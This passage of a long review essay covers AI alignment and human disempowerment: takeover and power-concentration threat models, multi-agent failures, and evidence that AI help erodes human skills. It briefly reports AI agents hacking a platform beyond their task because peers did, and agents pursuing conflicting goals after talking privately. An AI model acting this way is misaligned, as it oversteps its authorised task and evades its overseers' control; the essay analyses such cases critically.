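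One proposed alternative deliberately gives up intent alignment and builds systems that have no operator to obey. They would respect human rights, belong to society across generations, and resist anyone who tried to capture them, somewhat as universities and constitutional courts try to stay independent of governments. But a machine able to refuse a would-be dictator could also refuse a legitimate government trying to correct a mistake in the machine, and people would again live under a power they couldn't check.

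Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that misuse is a serious danger but deny that it follows from the meaning of "alignment". They argue that a system that shares only some people's goals has no reason to consider everyone else. But a system that serves everyone whose interests matter morally could be aligned without being a tool for some people to harm others.

Whoever controls a system can often change whom it serves. A company can use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to refuse to help with weapons, and somebody else who has the model can use the same method to train it to help. A small amount of further training can undo the original safeguards. A would-be dictator couldn't rely on an unaligned system to carry out a long plan. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore think that some of the main alignment techniques probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse while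 reducing the risk of an AI takeover, though they call the matter speculative.

The danger also depends on how well a machine follows its operators' changing goals. A machine that always adopts their latest goals is safer from their point of view, but it is also far more useful to a tyrant, because one that keeps its original goals may become useless for a scheme that takes years. The same is true of systems designed to be easy to correct, since whoever gains control of them can change them too.

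Social measures may avoid this trade-off. Slowing the race between companies or states would reduce both dangers. Independent risk assessments, liability for harm and checks on who is buying access might also reduce both. Publishing a powerful model for anyone to run is harder to judge, because it keeps power from concentrating in a few hands but also gives more people the chance to misuse the model.

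Power could end up with a few people without anyone planning a coup. Davidson notes that elites could let markets and competition run while everyone else lost their income and influence. He finds this version of gradual disempowerment the most convincing, and it does not require misaligned AI. It falls short of what Kulveit and colleagues claim, since some humans would remain in control, but everyone else would still be disempowered.

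### Different ways to lose power

Whether such a future disempowers humanity depends on the kind of power in question. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* distinguishes power over other people from the power to do things. Illegitimate power over someone always comes at that person's expense, but gaining the power to do things needn't come at anyone's expense. For example, a researcher who gets rich by curing cancer can do more, and so can the patients.

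Bales then describes three losses. One is domination, which Bales uses for illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means losing the ability to build a good life, for example by losing access to food, shelter or friends. Disenfranchisement means that humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilization. Bales is writing about machines that don't care whether people flourish, so the reasons he gives for expecting these losses don't carry over to aligned systems, but the distinctions do:

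| Future | Can people build good lives? | Do humans shape civilization? |
|---|---|---|
| People are comfortable but receive a tiny share of a machine-run economy | Yes | Hardly at all |
| People can't afford land, energy or food | No | No |
| One person rules through loyal machines | Only if the ruler allows it | One human does |
| People run Earth and machines run the rest of the galaxy | Yes | Only on Earth |

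The third row helps explain why Davidson and Kulveit can seem not to address each other's arguments. If one person rules through loyal machines, humanity as a species isn't disenfranchised in Bales's sense, although nearly every human is. The last row is Bales's own example, and he leaves open how bad it would be.

People who live comfortably but have little influence may still control what matters most to them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI, which supports Davidson's point that handing over decisions can be a gain. But people would need a way to take the decisions back if they no longer liked the results, and an institution that no longer needed them would have little reason to provide one.

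Commenting on Kulveit's online announcement of the paper, Matthew Barnett asked whether a gradual, peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. The aristocracy declined as industry grew, and few people regret it. But aristocrats lost power to people they had unjustly excluded, and they kept an ordinary citizen's share of it. Losing power to machines would be comparable only if the machines had interests that mattered morally and people also kept a fair share. Bales adds that even if such an arrangement would be just once the machines existed, we could still have good reason not to create it.

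### Does alignment add up?

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that alignment is usually a property of a single system, but much of the harm from AI could come from how systems, people and institutions affect one another. Großmann's general principle is that alignment "does not compose", so a guarantee about each member of a group doesn't give a guarantee about the group. If developers also align the group, they face the same problem when it interacts with other groups, or with a government that changes its rules in response.

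One of Großmann's examples is software that decides where to send the police. More patrols in one district find more crime there, and the software learns from those records and sends still more patrols. Researchers found that this loop can run out of control even if the police accurately record the crime wherever they go, so a reasonable response to accurate data can still produce a bad result.

Großmann also describes experiments with groups of AI agents. In one, organizations of several models achieved business goals better than single models but did worse on ethical criteria, although the models' developer had trained them to follow a set of ethical principles. In another, agents with a shared cooperative goal could talk in private, and some ended up pursuing conflicting goals even though no one had told them to collude. In a third, changing the order in which identical models spoke could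 substantially change the group's decision.

These results show that ordinary safety training doesn't reliably carry over to groups, but not that perfectly aligned agents would fail together. Großmann concedes that none of the studies established that the agents were perfectly aligned. The same problem applies to a real incident Großmann mentions, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task but that its peers were doing it, and continued. The group clearly influenced that agent, but a well-aligned agent would have refused.

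The best objection to Großmann's principle is that a system aligned with what people ideally value would judge its actions by their full consequences, because the function V scores whole futures, including everything other systems do in response. If a harmless-looking action would set off a chain of bad reactions, those reactions would already lower its score. Großmann replies that no system could predict an open society well enough to score actions this way. A superintelligence could predict much more than we can, but it would also have to predict other superintelligences.

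Still, sharing a goal makes the problem much easier. Suppose two systems both maximize V and must choose between two plans for the world's power grid. The future scores 10 if both choose the first plan, 8 if both choose the second, and 0 if they choose differently, because the grids won't fit together. They could fail by guessing wrong about each other, so even perfect alignment doesn't guarantee success. But either system can announce its choice, and the other has no reason to doubt it, because neither gains by lying. The two loyal advisers couldn't solve their dilemma this way, since each country would do better by breaking its word.

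Großmann's principle also applies to ideal-value alignment, but there it mostly describes a lack of information, which communication can reduce. With intent alignment, the systems pursue their users' conflicting goals, and better information may not help. Kulveit and colleagues call for research on "ecosystem alignment", which would try to align a whole society of people and machines, but such a society would need some agreement about its purpose. If different groups' ideals still conflicted after full reflection, systems serving different groups would again be in the position of the two countries, and each could correctly recommend defection.

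## Do human abilities decline when machines do the work?

People can take a decision back from a machine only if someone still knows how to make that decision. If relying on machines made people less capable, many of the dangers discussed so far would be worse, because people would be slower to notice that a machine was serving them badly and less able to manage without it.

The claim that abilities decline combines three claims. Deskilling happens to someone who has a skill and stops using it, such as a surgeon who hands her operations to a robot and ten years later can no longer operate. "Never-skilling", a term from medical education that *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) discusses, happens to a trainee who relies on AI from the beginning and never learns to operate. Cultural loss happens to a whole society. If nobody needs surgeons, medical schools stop teaching surgery, and eventually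 nobody can teach it. Deskilling might show up within months, but cultural loss would take generations, so nobody has observed it in an experiment on AI.

People usually do better with a good machine than without one, so a drop in performance when the machine is taken away isn't enough to establish that they have lost skill. Researchers have to test people without the machine and compare the results with their own earlier results, or with those of similar people who never had it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot in which students scored much higher on assignments that allowed AI than on supervised exams that didn't. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so researchers couldn't tell from the gap how AI had affected the students' abilities.

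### The enfeeblement argument

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) supposes that researchers have solved the technical problems of building machines that serve human preferences. He thinks humanity could still become "a race of lotus eaters", growing weaker as machines take over managing civilization.

Russell estimated in an interview with 80,000 Hours that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent human beings, or about ten years for everyone who has ever lived. He said they did it because they had to, and that cultures reward it with grades, praise and Nobel Prizes mostly because it is useful. If machines did everything useful, he thinks this system of rewards might decay very quickly unless people took steps to preserve it. He doesn't expect natural curiosity to replace it. Children who grow up in the wild learn to survive, but they don't write poetry or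 try to learn physics, so he concludes that scientific curiosity is a product of thousands of years of culture.

A skill can disappear even while people still teach it. Suppose 1,000 people have a skill, and each generation trains half as many successors as it has members. After five generations about 31 people have the skill, and after ten only one does.

The weakest step in Russell's argument is the inference that skills will stop being rewarded once they stop being useful. Many people learn the violin or ancient Greek although hardly anyone needs them to, and others admire them for it. But they are a minority, and most of them first learned to read and count in schools that exist largely because societies need people with those skills.

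Russell's picture of this future comes from E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. Its characters live alone in underground rooms, where a machine brings them food, music and beds, and they spend their time giving lectures and exchanging ideas. The machine's designers left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion, and "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole". When the music goes wrong and the bathwater starts to smell, people complain for a while and then get used to it. Eventually the apparatus that repairs the machine also breaks down, nobody can fix it, and their civilization collapses.

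Forster's characters become incurious and weak while the machine still works, then die when it stops because they can't manage without it. An aligned superintelligence could presumably maintain itself much better than Forster's machine, which would make a collapse less likely but wouldn't make people more capable.

### Doctors who got used to AI

Colonoscopy is well suited to studying deskilling because the same doctors perform it many times and clinics record what they find. The doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A standard measure of skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

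In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had begun using AI to help detect polyps during colonoscopy. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

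The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but AI may not have caused it. The researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so the rate could have fallen because of the season, a trend already under way, or a change in which patients had examinations without AI. For example, doctors might have used the new system on the patients they thought most likely to have adenomas.

A Norwegian trial, which Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, describe, found no such decline. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimeters across:

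| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After giving it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, the inexperienced group was about as good after using AI as before. Without that adjustment, the group appeared to keep about half of its gain. The three doctors who had found the fewest growths at the start performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the stronger doctors counted for more in the final figure.

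Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they examined some without it, while the Norwegians had given it up completely. Perhaps doctors pay less attention while they are used to having help, and recover once it is gone. Earlier research found that doctors' eyes travel less over the screen when the system is on, which fits this explanation. The experienced Norwegians may also have done no worse without the AI because it hadn't helped them before and they may never have come to rely on it.

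There is even some evidence against never-skilling in this field. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better at independent colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. But the study included only six doctors and used existing records, so the groups could have differed in other ways. The AI may also teach trainees where to look by marking spots on a screen, which is different from doing the examination for them.

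### Students and programmers who get the answers

The evidence that AI can interfere with learning is stronger, because researchers have run randomized trials. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports one of the largest, which involved nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute math sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced, and then they took an exam on similar problems without any help. During practice, some classes used only their books and notes, others had a GPT-4 chatbot, and a third group had a tutoring version that had been given the solutions and common mistakes but offered hints instead of answers.

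After adjusting for differences such as earlier grades, the average scores, out of 100, were roughly:

| Help during practice | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Tutoring chatbot | 65 | 32 |

Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better than the comparison group in practice but 17 percent worse on the exam. The tutoring version removed almost all of the harm, but its users learned no more than the students with books, despite doing more than twice as well in practice. Students with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

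The ordinary chatbot was also right only 51 percent of the time when the researchers asked it for answers to the practice problems, so its mistakes may have misled students. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, checks this by comparing problems the chatbot usually got right with problems it usually got wrong, and concludes that students were harmed mainly by using it as a crutch. The paper's figures imply that an error-free chatbot would have lowered exam scores by about 3.5 points, compared with about 5.4 for the real one. The margin of error on that estimate includes no harm, so the result supports the crutch explanation but doesn't prove it.

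Adults who already know a profession can have the same trouble when they learn something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for running several tasks at once. Half could use an AI assistant while they completed two tasks with Trio, and then everyone took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the company where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent. The biggest gap was in finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, since some people spent up to 11 minutes talking to the assistant.

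Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the people with AI by how they had used it:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
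| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Programmers who asked the assistant about concepts did about as well on the quiz as the average programmer without AI, and they needed only two and a half minutes more than those who had the assistant write everything. This doesn't show that anyone can avoid the harm by asking better questions, because the groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own approach. Those who asked about concepts may have been more interested in learning. The overall difference between programmers with and without AI doesn't have this problem, because the study assigned the assistant at random.

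An assistant that is always right can still hinder the development of human skills. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 American adults solve puzzles by putting six objects in order according to logical rules. In the middle part of the experiment, some participants could give up a fraction of a point to see the correct position of one object, and one group had to give up less than another. Everyone then solved more puzzles without help.

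All three groups improved. By the end, people without AI placed 1.95 more objects correctly per minute than at the start, compared with 1.66 for people with expensive help and 1.32 for people with cheap help. The evidence for these differences is weak, and they could be due to chance. In the final part, all groups were about equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had AI. The group with expensive help took 87, so having some help available didn't by itself slow people down.

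Within the groups, people who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. After taking this into account, Wu and colleagues found no link between how often people asked and how much they improved. They also describe an earlier experiment on mathematics and reading in which AI raised people's scores at first, but people became less persistent and did worse once they had to work alone.

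Longer-term records fit the idea that AI's effect on skill depends on whether it replaces practice or adds to it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. A certain pattern in practice records was associated with slower skill growth among ordinary users, but not among those on elite contest rosters. The study suggests that qualifying for the contests filters out people who let AI do their practice for them. This is plausible, but people who qualify also differ from other programmers in talent and ambition.

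### Tutors that leave the work to students

If the problem is that people skip practice, a machine that makes them practice should help them learn. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* cites a trial in which students with an AI tutor learned more, in less time, than students in an active learning class, which was built around exercises and discussion. The tutor's designers made sure that students completed the reasoning themselves.

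A trial in Sierra Leone also found a gain. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms. For eight weeks, teachers in half of the classrooms used the "Guided Learning" version of Google's Gemini in about half of their lessons. Scores in those classrooms rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others, enough to move an average student past about 10 percent of their peers. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Google equates this gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress.

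The tutoring chatbot in Turkey also gave hints instead of answers, but students who used it learned no more than those with books. Comparing the two trials can't show why the results differed, because the countries, the AI models and the time students spent with the tutor were also different.

How much a tutor helps probably depends on what the students are trying to do. In Sierra Leone, where teachers led the lessons, Google says that students were trying to understand something rather than get an answer in over 90 percent of conversations. FutureEd reports Anthropic's finding that many American college students, by contrast, appear to use its model Claude to get answers. Even students who have a good tutor in an ordinary chat window can easily switch to an AI that will do their homework.

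### Asking a machine what to do

Solving equations and finding adenomas are narrow skills. The larger fear is that people will stop running their own lives, and that depends more on whether they hand over decisions about what to believe and how to treat one another. *Who's in Charge?* looks for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It uses an automated method to find those that could lead people to believe false things, adopt value judgments that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values.

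Severe cases were rare. Even the most common kind, in which the conversation could seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though that rate still affects many people when a product has millions of users. In some of the clearest cases of dependence, people had the model write their romantic messages across 50 to 100 or more exchanges. It supplied the exact words, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before replying, and people came back for the next instruction without learning to manage alone. A few later regretted sending messages the model had drafted, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

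People gave above-average ratings to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm. Among rated conversations, these also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or something else had changed. These findings don't show whether people's abilities declined, because someone who asks a machine what to text may have been bad at it before. Researchers would have to follow people over time to find out. But if people like being told what to do, a company that trains its models on users' approval has a reason to build models that give them instructions.

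### Go players and older tools

Computer programs have played the board game Go better than any human for about a decade. AlphaGo beat the world champion, Ke Jie, in 2017, and anyone can now study with stronger programs at home. If superior machines always weakened people, professional Go players should have become worse.

Professional Go players made better moves after superhuman Go programs appeared. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used such a program to score 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. They found that players also began to try more moves that nobody had played before, and that these tended to be good.

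Some of this improvement may be memorization. A player who memorizes the openings a program plays most will score well when a similar program rates the moves, and professional chess has a comparable problem with players imitating machines. But players still have to make their own decisions once the game moves beyond familiar positions.

The more important limit is that Go players use the machine to prepare for games they must play without it. They also have rankings, prize money and rivals who are studying just as hard. A radiologist whose hospital wants the fastest correct diagnosis will never have to compete without the machine. Wu and colleagues summarize an experiment with chess players in which the effect of AI also depended on whether it told players which move to make or only directed their attention to something important.

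Older tools replaced some skills without making people less capable overall. Shen and Tamkin mention accounting software, which let accountants spend less time on calculations and more on finding better ways to keep books and plan taxes. Factory workers similarly moved from manual labor to supervising robots. In both cases people used other skills more because the machine couldn't do the whole job, but a superintelligence could do the tax planning and the supervision too.

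### What would carry over to an aligned superintelligence?

The exact percentages from these experiments probably wouldn't apply to a superintelligence, because they depend on particular products, many of them designed to finish tasks quickly and please paying customers. The results about how people learn are more likely to apply.

A superintelligence wouldn't make the errors that current machines make, but those errors seem to explain only part of the harm. The assistant in the puzzle experiment was always right, and the one the programmers used could write correct code for both tasks. People learned less because the machine did the part of the work they would have learned from. Greater accuracy wouldn't prevent this, and a superintelligence could leave people with less practice because it could do more of the work.

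How a superintelligence responded to students would depend on what "aligned" means. In Turkey, students' most common message to the ordinary chatbot was "What is the answer?" An intent-aligned system would normally tell them, unless it guessed that they really wanted to learn. A system aligned with present preferences would have little reason to act differently, since the students didn't notice they were learning less, and Claude's users gave high ratings to conversations that could harm them. The findings about people using AI as a crutch and becoming dependent on it therefore apply most directly to these two kinds of alignment.

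A system with ideal-value alignment would know about this research, and it would count a loss of ability as a harm if people would regret it on reflection. It could find out which kind of teaching worked for each person, and would have no reason to prefer the kind that sold best. But it couldn't both do someone's work for them and give them the experience of having done it. Better teaching could reduce what people lose by choosing one over the other, though whether the system should sometimes refuse to help is a separate question.

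Motivation is the largest gap in the evidence. The Turkish exams counted toward students' grades, Wu and colleagues paid for correct answers, and Go players wanted to win. They all also lived in societies where most adults need skills to earn a living. Russell's argument is about what happens when that need disappears, and no trial has removed it. The experiments could therefore greatly underestimate the decline. They could also overestimate it, because a superintelligence might be far better than any teacher at motivating people to learn.

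A loss of skill also does less practical harm if the machine is nearly always there. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28 percent of examinations alone and 40 percent with a machine, but relying on the machine lowers their unaided rate to 22 percent. If the machine is available in a share *p* of examinations, the overall rate is

40*p* + 22(1 − *p*) = 22 + 18*p*.

This is more than 28 whenever *p* is greater than one third, so patients could be better off with less skillful doctors as long as the machine worked more often than that.

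An average like this hides rare disasters. According to Bastani and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots minimize their use of autopilot so that they could still fly safely when it failed. Forster's characters would have had an excellent average until everything stopped at once. An aligned superintelligence would presumably account for that danger by making itself more reliable or keeping enough people in practice.

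A superintelligence could also make cultural loss easier to reverse. In the past, knowledge of a craft often died with the last person who had it. A superintelligence could remember how to do everything people had ever done, and teach it to anyone who asked. Even if the 1,000 experts dwindled to none, their skill would still be recoverable if somebody wanted it and was willing to do the work.

Some lost skills are not worth recovering. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of navigating by the stars, which people with GPS can forget without losing any control over their lives. It argues that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those judgments. Someone who thinks exercising abilities is good in itself will want to keep more skills than these.

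Unlike navigating by the stars, judging what a machine is doing is an ability people need in order to decide which of their other abilities they can safely lose. A schoolteacher who forgets how to do long division can still run her classroom. But if she can no longer tell a good essay from a bad one, she can't tell whether the machine is teaching her pupils to write, and she may not see why that matters.

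## Could an aligned system protect people by helping less?

If too much help makes people weaker or less free, an obvious remedy is for the machine to help less. It could let the teacher grade essays herself even though it grades them better. An intent-aligned system would do this only if its operator told it to, and a system that satisfied present preferences would do it only for people who already wanted to do the work themselves. A system aligned with ideal values would show the right amount of restraint by definition, but the definition doesn't tell designers how much restraint is right or what form it should take.

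### A world with better rules

At the end of *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky bases his answer on *stare decisis*, the legal principle that courts follow earlier decisions. He had taken it for the kind of deference he disliked in his Orthodox Jewish schooling, which treated medieval rabbis as wiser than modern ones. He changed his mind when he learned that its purpose is predictability. People can sign contracts and make plans only if they can foresee how a court will treat them, and a judge who looked for the best possible outcome in every case would make that harder.

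Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence could help people by improving the rules of their world and not intervening beyond that. The rules would be stable and simple enough for people to use, as they use the laws of physics. Nobody prays to gravity to spare their airplane, because everyone knows that gravity doesn't change for individuals. People learn how it works and build wings. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that this is the best kind of help, only that any alternative should be at least as good.

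Suppose one of the rules is that broken bones heal within a week. A climber then knows what a fall would do to her, and she still decides how carefully to climb. If a machine instead watched every climb and chose when to catch her, she would have to plan around its assessment of her. One reader of the essay felt the same way about unemployment benefits, and preferred a fixed weekly sum for a fixed number of weeks to payments that depended on whether an official thought the money would encourage laziness.

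Another reader doubted that improved rules could be simple. Gravity applies to anything with mass, but a rule that no child dies by accident needs something intelligent to recognize children and accidents. People might end up living under an alien mind and mistake it for nature. Yudkowsky replied that people only have to understand the rules, not the process behind them. A judge's reasoning is far more complicated than the equations of electromagnetism, yet people can often predict it because they can reason in a similar way. He thinks modern legal systems are far too hard to understand, and proposes that one person should be able to read the entire law in a month.

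A later commenter pointed out that simply worded rules leave more cases unclear. If a teenager skis down a slope after an avalanche warning and dies, someone has to decide whether that was an accident, which means judging individual cases again. Yudkowsky's proposal therefore works best for rules that need little interpretation, like the one about bones. People would also have to live with any mistakes in the rules unless they kept a right to amend them, but then the superintelligence would have to intervene again whenever they did.

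### Agency as a separate goal

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) propose a machine that keeps helping people but takes into account how its help affects their future choices. They define agency as having several worthwhile goals to choose from, now and later, and the means to reach them.

They describe an intent-aligned system as one that looks for the action people would rate most highly, given what they intend. They expect two problems. First, people can't properly judge very complicated actions, so the system may find actions that people accept without noticing what they have lost. Feeling in control is poor protection, because people can feel that way when they aren't. Second, the system's actions affect what people intend next. Someone with a few simple, predictable wishes is easier to satisfy than someone with many difficult ones,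 so a system that learns from experience may learn to simplify what people want, even if it doesn't seek power or deceive anyone.

This second argument requires a system that seeks approval over a long period. A system that tried only to carry out today's request would gain nothing from making later requests easier to fulfill. Many people also don't want their wishes reshaped, and a system that ignored this would not be intent-aligned in Christiano's sense. The argument applies better to a system that maximizes ratings, and training for high ratings is a common way to try to produce intent alignment.

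To protect agency, Mitelut and colleagues assign a value *f*(*g*) to each goal *g* open to a person, which reflects how much the goal would contribute to the person's well-being and whether they could achieve it. The person's total freedom is the sum of these values. The system then chooses the action with the highest sum of two terms, one for expected approval and one for the freedom people would have afterward.

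A plain total would let a big improvement in one goal make up for the complete loss of another. To prevent this, the proposal multiplies the new value of any goal that has become worse by a penalty factor, ζ. But the formula fails in exactly the case it is meant for, because a goal that has disappeared has a value of zero, and zero times any factor is still zero. Suppose a woman has three goals worth 10 each, and ζ is −50. The last column shows a version that instead subtracts three times whatever value a goal has lost:

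| Action | Values of the three goals | Plain total | With ζ = −50 | Subtracting 3 × the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Improve one goal and damage another | 40, 10, 1 | 51 | 0 | 24 |
| Improve one goal and destroy another | 40, 10, 0 | 50 | 50 | 20 |

With the published formula, the system won't damage the third goal but will destroy it. With the corrected formula, it does nothing, as intended. The mistake is easy to fix and doesn't discredit the general idea, but it shows how a formula meant to protect people's options could do the opposite.

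Mitelut and colleagues would count the agency of everyone an action affects, not just the user's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) offers some experimental support for this. It simulated assistants that helped one user in small grid worlds that also contained a bystander. The bystander lost some ability to affect what happened in 27 to 96 percent of the worlds, and the share depended strongly on the assistant's objective and how capable it was.

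Predicting every effect on everyone's future choices would take far too many resources, so Mitelut and colleagues suggest checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a shortcut. This check would catch gross harms such as slavery and arbitrary arrest, but a teacher could lose the ability to judge an essay without anyone violating her rights.

### What the simulations show

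The same paper reports simulations of a person who repeatedly chooses among four options. In the first, all four pay the same on average, and the person picks at random 10,000 times. An AI watches and estimates the value of each option from recent results. Averaged over ten runs, it ranked the options best this often:

| Chance of a reward | Size of the reward | How often the AI ranked it best |
|---|---|---|
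| 100% | 1 | 23% |
| 25% | 4 | 28% |
| 10% | 10 | 31% |
| 1% | 100 | 18% |

The AI had exact information about what each reward was worth to the person but still formed preferences that the person didn't have, because luck affected its estimates.

In the next simulation, the value of each option drifts at random, and without an AI the person keeps using all four. A second version adds an AI that recommends the option it considers best and slightly raises that option's value to the person. Each nudge is only 1/200 as strong as the random influences, yet by the end the person almost always chooses the same option. If the AI knows only the person's original values, the effect is weaker but still occurs.

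Such a weak influence can eventually outweigh random changes partly because random steps mostly cancel out. After *n* steps of size 1, each equally likely to go up or down, a value has typically moved about √*n* from where it started. A steady push of 1/200 per step moves it *n*/200. After 10,000 steps, the random movement is about 100 and the push has added 50. After 40,000 steps, both are about 200, and after a million, the random movement is about 1,000 and the push has added 5,000. In the simulation, the push also reinforces itself, since an option that has become more valuable is more likely to be recommended next.

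The simulations don't show that a real assistant would do this. Mitelut and colleagues assumed that a recommendation makes an option more valuable to the person, and their simulated person never gets bored or suspicious. The person also collected more reward with the AI than without it, so someone who cares only about satisfaction would see no harm in the result. The researchers call it catastrophic because they care about the lost options themselves. When they set a hard limit on how far the AI could shift any option's value, the options survived, a result they describe as trivial.

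A commenter on an online summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* objected that people typically value having a choice among good options, so a machine that learned human values would learn this one too. The reply was that human values are flexible, and unless agency has priority, a system will keep trading it away for goals that are easier to satisfy. The commenter is right about ideal-value alignment. The reply is stronger for a system that follows present preferences, because the system will have helped shape the preferences it later learns.

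*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) goes further and drops the person's goals. It builds on a measure called empowerment, which is roughly how much information a person's actions can carry into the future state of the world. If someone can reliably bring about any of eight outcomes, their empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If everything they do leads to the same outcome, it is zero. For example, a person has no empowerment over their bank balance if a machine always tops it up to exactly a million dollars. The paper proposes a way to combine such measures fairly across people, and its working hypothesis is that a machine could be both safe and useful without any other goal. But counting outcomes ignores which ones matter. A choice among eight brands of soap also gives 3 bits, and a patient may prefer being cured to having a choice of many outcomes in which they stay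 ill.

### Aiming at flourishing

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that developers should aim directly at people's flourishing. They call most existing alignment work "negative" because it tries to prevent harm, for example by training models to refuse dangerous requests. An AI tutor could pass every safety test and still teach nobody anything. They compare this work to twentieth-century psychology, which concentrated on mental illness and learned much less about what makes a life good.

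A positively aligned system would actively support human and ecological flourishing while remaining safe and cooperative. Its users would help decide what flourishing means for them, and no single institution would decide for everyone. Unlike coherent extrapolated volition, positive alignment doesn't assume that humanity's values would converge.

Developers would start by deciding how to measure flourishing. They would then choose training text for what it contains as well as what it leaves out, adding more examples of people treating one another well and ethical ideas from more cultures. In later training, they could reward qualities such as honesty and helpfulness separately instead of combining them into one score. They would also use records of very long interactions so that a model could learn when to resist a request that conflicts with the user's stated long-term goals. A memory of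 the user's projects could help it distinguish a lasting aim from a passing impulse.

Most current tests of whether models support flourishing evaluate a single answer. Laukkonen and colleagues want researchers to follow users over time to see whether the system builds their abilities or makes them dependent on it. Because such studies are slow, they also suggest quicker measures. Under one, help succeeds only if the person finishes the task while building the skills to do it alone or to supervise it as an expert would. A chatbot that raises practice scores but lowers exam scores would fail. A superintelligence might also fail on many tasks, however well it taught, because no human could ever do them alone or supervise them expertly.

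These are plans for research, and nobody has shown that a model trained this way makes people's lives better. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests how well assistants support people's capacity to shape their own future, and its results suggest that this aim can conflict with the current practice of training models to follow instructions.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and behavior Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic already asks them to weigh people's long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. This includes legal but very dangerous decisions, although Claude may express concern. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming,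 so Claude should usually just write it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest.

Anthropic applies a similar standard to beliefs. People already depend on doctors and encyclopedias whose claims they can't check, and this is healthy as long as how much they trust a source depends on how reliable it is. By this standard, the schoolteacher may trust a grading machine if she or someone she has reason to rely on would find out when it started making mistakes.

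The constitution describes what Anthropic intends, which isn't evidence of how its models behave. Its approach to restraint differs from that of *Positive Alignment* mainly in who decides whether a system guides users and toward what. *Positive Alignment* proposes that users choose, while the constitution gives Claude some room to infer the answer. The test of what a person would endorse on reflection is a small-scale version of ideal-value alignment, and both have the weakness that somebody has to predict what people would endorse.

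### Who decides how much help is good for you?

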